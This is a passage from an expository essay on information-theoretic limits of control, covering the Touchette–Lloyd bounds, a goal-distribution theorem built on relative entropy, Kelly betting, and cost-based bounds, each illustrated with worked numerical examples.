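This follows from the limit for a single target if we replace the action's information about the state with the reading's, and the blurred policy's success rate with that of the best blind policy. Neither original quantity can exceed its replacement, so the changes can only raise the ceiling, and they remove the need to know what the controller does. The theorem of Majumdar and colleagues also covers rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 and other measures of divergence, and they extend it to tasks with many steps.

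Suppose a sensor reads one digit of the 5-bit password. The best blind policy succeeds in 1/32 of runs, the reading contains 1 bit, and the ceiling on the success rate is about 39%. The controller succeeds in only 1/16 of runs, because it still must guess four digits. A different 1-bit sensor could reach the ceiling by reporting the whole password correctly 39% of the time and a wrong one otherwise.

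The ceiling can show which of two sensors suits a task better. If some policy using one sensor does better than the ceiling for the other, no software can make the other sensor match it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a drone avoiding obstacles. Even a very noisy depth sensor is good enough if a fixed sequence of moves always gets the drone through, but the same sensor can limit how well the drone flies if the gaps may be anywhere.

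## Touchette–Lloyd bounds restated for goals and utilities

The limits on ranking bits apply to preference orderings. *Proof Explained* leaves a similar question open for utilities, namely whether a policy that achieves a certain expected utility must have actions that contain some minimum amount of information about the initial state. The simplest approach is to replace entropy with expected utility in the Touchette–Lloyd bound and change nothing else, but this gives an inequality that is true and useless.

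### Why expected utility gives an empty bound

Suppose a utility function u applies to states both before and after control. Taking action a in state x changes expected utility by

g(x,a) = Σᵧ P(y|x,a) · u(y) − u(x)

A policy's overall gain is the average of g(x,a) over the states and actions that occur, so it can't exceed the largest value, g(x*,a*). A blind policy that always takes a* achieves this value if the system always starts in x*. The blind maximum covers every initial distribution, including this one, so no policy can exceed it. The bound would still hold if we added I(X;A) to it, but we could never infer from an observed gain that I(X;A) is above zero.

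For example, let the utility of a five-digit string be its number of zeros, which averages 2.5 for a uniform draw. In the string machine, a controller that reads all five digits of a uniform draw and sets them to zero gains 2.5 on average, while every blind policy gains nothing on average. But if the machine always draws 11111, a blind policy that always sends 11111 gains 5. This is the most any blind policy can gain from any starting distribution, and it is twice the gain of the first controller, which needs 5 bits of information.

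A commenter on *Proof Explained* found this result by starting from Wentworth's translation of utility into description length, and suspected that the freedom to vary the initial distribution caused it. With a password lock, for instance, the blind maximum includes the case where everyone already knows the password. A second commenter had run into the same obstacle when trying to prove a utility version, and attributed it to expected utility being linear in the probabilities.

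The problem doesn't arise for entropy because entropy is concave, so a mixture has at least as much of it as its parts have on average. The original proof groups the initial states by the action they trigger. This lowers the average entropy by exactly I(X;A), which is the information term in the bound. Grouping states doesn't change their average utility. The controller that reads all five digits sorts the 32 draws into 32 groups of one, which reduces the average entropy from 5 bits to zero before the machine acts, but the average number of zeros is still 2.5.

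### Goals as probability distributions

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail published a blog post that replaces entropy with relative entropy. The post has not been peer reviewed, and its author reports substantial help with the proofs from the AI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Low entropy means a large relative entropy from the uniform distribution, so the original theorem limits how far a controller can push a system away from uniformity. The same proof works for any reference distribution Q:

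D(P_Y||Q) − D(P_X||Q) ≤ B_Q + I(X;A)

Here P_X and P_Y are the distributions before and after control, and B_Q is the maximum of the left side under blind control. People more often want to approach a particular distribution than to get away from one, but the proof doesn't carry over to that case. This is because grouping the initial states by action moves the groups away from Q by I(X;A) on average, which helps movement away from Q and hinders movement towards it.

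The author therefore drops the blind maximum and compares a policy with its blurred version, starting from the same initial distribution. The goal is a set of probabilities G(y|x), which specifies how often each outcome should follow each initial state. A policy's loss measures how far it is from this goal:

L = Σₓ P(x) · D( G(·|x) || P(·|x) )

where P(·|x) is the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces from state x. If the goal is to succeed every time, the relative entropy for each state is −log p(x), where p(x) is the success rate in that state.

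The baseline can also use partial information about the state, such as the first two digits of a string. The blurred policy then averages the original policy's action probabilities over all states that give the baseline the same information. The theorem concerns only the information about the state that the actions contain beyond what the baseline has. If the baseline has no information about the state, this reduces to the ordinary blurred policy and I(X;A), as in the examples below.

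The difference in loss between the blurred policy and the original is

L(blurred) − L(policy) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ G(y|x) · log [ P(y|x) / P_b(y|x) ]

where P_b is the distribution that the blurred policy produces. By the data-processing inequality, the information satisfies

I(X;A) ≥ Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) · log [ P(y|x) / P_b(y|x) ]

The two right-hand sides contain the same logarithms, but the first weights them by how often the outcomes should occur and the second by how often they do occur. If the policy meets its goal exactly, the weights are equal, so the information is at least the loss of the blurred policy.

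When the policy misses its goal, the theorem needs a correction. In outline, it becomes

I(X;A) ≥ L(blurred) − L(policy) − c · √L(policy)

where c depends on the problem. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probabilities in two distributions can differ when their relative entropy is small.

The best blind policy has no more loss than the blurred policy, so it can replace the blurred policy in the theorem. The resulting bound is weaker but applies to every policy with a given loss. The author compares it to rate–distortion theory, which studies the fewest bits needed to describe something to a given accuracy.

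### The umbrella problem

Suppose it rains on half of all days. Each day an agent goes out with an umbrella, goes out without one, or stays at home. The agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella on a rainy day or without one on a dry day, and its goal is to succeed every day.

A blind policy that always takes the umbrella never succeeds on dry days, so its loss is infinite. The best blind policy tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and its loss is 1 bit. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time in either kind of weather has a loss of −log 0.99, or 0.014 bits. Even after the correction, the theorem guarantees that this policy's actions contain some information about the weather.

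The Touchette–Lloyd bound puts no useful lower limit on I(X;A) here. The weather has 1 bit of entropy, and the outcome, success or failure, has 0.08 bits under the 99% policy, so ΔH is 0.92 bits. But an agent who always stays at home always fails, so the outcome has zero entropy and the blind maximum is 1 bit. The bound therefore only requires I(X;A) to be at least −0.08 bits, which every policy satisfies.

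The same example shows why the new theorem needs a correction. Suppose the policy's errors are wrong choices about the umbrella. Its actions then contain 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits of information, but its loss is 0.99 bits lower than the blurred policy's. Without the correction, the theorem would require more information than the policy has.

A correction proportional to the loss would be too small. Suppose the goal is to succeed 90% of the time in either kind of weather, and two policies fall slightly short. The excess in the table is how much the uncorrected theorem would overstate the information.

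| Success rate | Loss | Information | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.00076 | 0.500 | 0.030 |
| 89.9% | 0.0000080 | 0.528 | 0.0032 |

Getting ten times closer to the goal reduces the excess about tenfold but the loss about a hundredfold, so the excess shrinks like the square root of the loss. The author reaches the same conclusion from a variant of the theorem with the best possible coefficient for the square-root term, though the post states this variant without proof.

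### Finding the best blind policy

To use the weaker bound, one needs to know the loss of the best blind policy. The author gives a procedure that starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly multiplies each action's probability by

f(a) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ G(y|x) · P(y|x,a) / P(y|x)

where P(y|x) comes from the current policy. An action gains weight if it produces wanted outcomes that the current policy produces too rarely.

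Suppose a policy must label pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, without looking at them. It can answer "cat", answer "dog", or defer to an existing label that is right 99% of the time. The probability of deferring starts at 1/3, rises to about 0.50 after one round and 0.66 after two, and exceeds 0.99 after ten. The procedure approaches the best blind policy, which always defers.

After n rounds, the loss exceeds the minimum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, divided by n. The goal must be attainable, meaning that for every outcome it calls for, some action has a chance of producing that outcome. The goal of turning every string into 11111 isn't attainable in the matching game. The author notes that the procedure belongs to a known family, the Richardson–Lucy algorithms, and that the mathematics isn't new. Its advantage over the blind maximum is that it involves only the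 initial distribution that actually occurs.

The post's second main example concerns a service with six possible faults and five repair actions. Consider a version in which the faults are equally likely, one action repairs the first two, and each of the other actions repairs one of the remaining four. An operator who always picks the right repair has zero loss. The best blind policy uses the first action a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, so its loss is

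(1/3) · log 3 + (2/3) · log 6 = 2.25 bits

The procedure finds this policy in one round because no two actions repair the same fault. The theorem therefore guarantees 2.25 bits of information, exactly the amount the operator's actions contain.

For the same operator, the Touchette–Lloyd bound guarantees only 0.26 bits. The operator reduces entropy from log 6 = 2.58 bits to zero, because the service always comes back. A blind action can reduce entropy by at most log 5 = 2.32 bits. This happens when an action repairs only the sixth fault and the other five are equally likely, because the action then always fails and the final entropy is again zero.

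The procedure also works when some actions are unavailable, which suggests a test of whether a policy suits the dynamics as well as the state. For example, an experimenter could take a program that reliably solves a Rubik's cube and prevent it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so a program that makes full use of the cube's structure should still succeed. If it fails nine times in ten, its earlier success depended on a narrower set of moves than it seemed to.

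### What a distribution and an ordering can express

A goal distribution can require variety. In the post's example, a poker player with a fairly strong hand, such as a pair of nines, faces an aggressive raise. A good player sometimes raises again, sometimes calls and sometimes folds, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing, so the goal distribution for this situation has high entropy. Shuffling a deck of cards is a simpler case. The dealer wants every order of the cards to be equally likely, which a uniform goal distribution can express exactly but a preference ordering can't.

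On the other hand, a goal distribution penalises results that are better than it specifies. If the goal is Wentworth's model for the utilities 0, 3 and 4, a policy that always gets the best outcome has an infinite loss, even though no policy is better under those utilities, because the goal also gives the other two outcomes positive probability. An ordering doesn't penalise better results, and neither does Wentworth's measure, which uses the relative entropy in the opposite direction and adds the entropy of the outcome.

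The goal theorem can guarantee more or less information than the single-target limit. Suppose a display shows whatever string the controller sends, and the goal is for the display to match five binary digits drawn uniformly at random. A controller that copies the draw has zero loss, while the best blind policy has a loss of 5 bits, so the theorem guarantees 5 bits of information. But all 32 displayed strings are equally likely under both the copying policy and its blurred version. No ordering of the strings can distinguish the two, so the single-target limit guarantees no information. An ordering could distinguish them only if the outcome were redefined to include whether the display matches the draw.

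Suppose the string machine's controller clears every string except 11111, which it leaves alone, and only 00000 counts as success. The controller succeeds in 31 of 32 runs, and its blurred version succeeds in one of 32. The limit for a single target guarantees 4.64 bits of information, but the goal theorem guarantees none, because the controller never succeeds from 11111 and so its loss is infinite.

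### A utility with a one-for-one limit

Kelly betting is a strategy for repeated bets that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For this utility, each bit of information adds at most one bit of growth.

Suppose X is the winner of a race. A gambler stakes a fraction b(x) of their wealth on each horse x, and each dollar staked on the winner returns o(x) dollars. The race multiplies the gambler's wealth by b(x)·o(x), so the average growth rate, in doublings per race, is

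W = Σₓ P(x) · log [ b(x) · o(x) ] = Σₓ P(x) · log o(x) − H(X) − D(P||b)

The first two terms don't depend on the stakes. The last is smallest when b = P, so the best strategy is to stake money on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, whatever the odds.

If the gambler gets a tip S before the race, the best stakes are P(x|s), and H(X|S) replaces H(X) in the formula. The growth rate therefore rises by

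H(X) − H(X|S) = I(X;S)

A gambler who uses the tip poorly gains less. If X is the state and the gambler's stakes are the action A, the gain over the best stakes chosen without the tip is at most I(X;A).

Take a fair coin and a bet that doubles any money placed on the correct side. Without a tip, the best growth rate is zero. A tip that is right three times in four contains 0.19 bits of information. The gambler should stake three quarters of their wealth on the side the tip favours and the rest on the other. Wealth is then multiplied by 1.5 when the tip is right and by 0.5 when it is wrong, so the growth rate is

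¾ · log 1.5 + ¼ · log 0.5 = 0.19 bits

At this rate, wealth doubles about every 5.3 bets. With a perfect tip, it doubles on every bet, which is 1 bit of growth for 1 bit of information.

Expected log wealth, like any expected utility, is linear in the probabilities. The Kelly limit would therefore also be empty if it used a blind maximum over all initial distributions, because that maximum would include a gambler who bets on a race whose winner everyone knows. The Kelly limit avoids this by comparing the informed and blind gamblers on the same race.

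But using the same initial distribution doesn't guarantee a one-for-one limit. A single password can be worth any amount of utility to someone facing a lock. The gambler's case is different because money bet on one horse can't be bet on the others, and because logarithmic utility is negative infinity when the gambler loses everything.

This reasoning extends to investments in general, such as shares. Let R(x) be the factor by which a tipped investor's wealth exceeds that of the best blind investor when the result is x. For any given tip, the average of R(x) under the untipped probabilities is at most 1, because otherwise the blind investor's wealth could grow faster if they moved a little money into the tipped investor's portfolio. The products P(x)·R(x) therefore add up to at most 1 and behave like probabilities, so the average of log R(x), under the probabilities given the tip s, is at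 most D(P(·|s)||P). Averaged over all tips, this limit is I(X;S).

The limit fails if utility is wealth itself. A gambler with the same three-in-four tip who stakes everything on every bet multiplies their expected wealth by 1.5 each time. The base-2 logarithm of 1.5 is 0.58, about three times the information in the tip. But the gambler has a 94% chance of losing everything within ten bets.

The Kelly limit also needs no correction term, unlike the goal theorem, because the logarithm is taken before averaging rather than after. In the umbrella problem, the loss depends on the logarithm of a success rate averaged over many days, so a few failures have little effect on it. The gambler's growth rate averages the logarithms of the returns on individual bets, so a single total loss makes it minus infinity.

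### Costs other than entropy

Engineers usually minimise a cost, such as the squared distance from a target. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, compared controllers with the best open-loop controller for the same system. The saving in expected cost satisfies

J(open) − J(closed) ≤ ρ(I)

where I is the mutual information between the control actions and the system's path, and ρ is a function that never decreases and is zero when I is zero. A controller that beats every blind one must therefore have some information. But the proof defines ρ(s) as the largest saving available to controllers with at most s bits, so the inequality is almost true by definition. It doesn't determine how much a bit is worth.

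Bania also proved that, under two further assumptions, the saving is at most proportional to the information. The first is that similar strategies have similar costs. The second is that a strategy's information grows at least in proportion to its distance from the nearest blind strategy. The second assumption, which he considered natural, fails easily because he measured distance by the largest difference over all possible sensor readings. By this measure, a controller that reacts strongly, but only to extremely rare readings, is far from every blind strategy even though its actions contain almost no information.

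For squared error, the exchange rate is more definite. Among distributions with a given mean square, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a system with high entropy can't have a small mean squared error. Suppose the controller adds A to a normally distributed quantity with a mean of zero and variance P, so that Y = X + A. The mean squared distance of Y from zero is then at least

P · 2^(−2·I(X;A))

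One bit can therefore reduce the squared error to a quarter of its original value at best, and two bits to a sixteenth. A controller that subtracts the right fraction of a noisy reading reaches this limit.

Bania's more general version of this limit assumes that information can lower the final entropy by at most I(X;A) below the lowest value a blind policy can achieve from the same initial distribution. This is false in general, as the game with the strings 10101 and 11111 shows, but true for Y = X + A, because adding a fixed amount doesn't change a distribution's entropy. For other dynamics, one can repair the limit by replacing the lowest blind entropy with H(X) − B, where B is Touchette and Lloyd's maximum blind entropy reduction.

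The original proof also gives a limit in units of cost for any concave measure of spread. If F is such a measure, the same steps lead to

F(X) − F(Y) ≤ B_F + [ F(X) − Σₐ P(a) · F(X|a) ]

where B_F is the blind maximum for F. For entropy, the bracket is I(X;A), and for anything linear it is zero. For variance, the bracket is the variance of the best estimate of X that one could make from the action. When Y = X + A, a blind policy can't reduce variance, so the controller can remove at most as much variance as this estimate accounts for. The limit holds whether or not X is normally distributed, but it counts information by its relevance to the cost and doesn't convert bits into variance. According to Bania, Delvenne and Sandberg (2013), in *Towards a thermodynamics of control*, also suggested a way to extend the Touchette–Lloyd inequality to more general cost functions.

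All these limits take the dynamics as given. A post on how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment treats the dynamics as unknown and considers rewards collected over many steps. It reports that, for any non-constant reward function, the mutual information between an optimal policy and its environment depends only on the number of states and actions. The amount follows from symmetry. If there are n states and m actions, and relabelling the actions in any state yields an equally probable environment, then each of the mⁿ ways to assign an action to every state is equally likely to be optimal. If each environment also has a single optimal policy, that policy contains n·log₂ m bits about its environment. With 32 states and four actions, this is 64 bits, although a single action can contain at most 2 bits about the current state.
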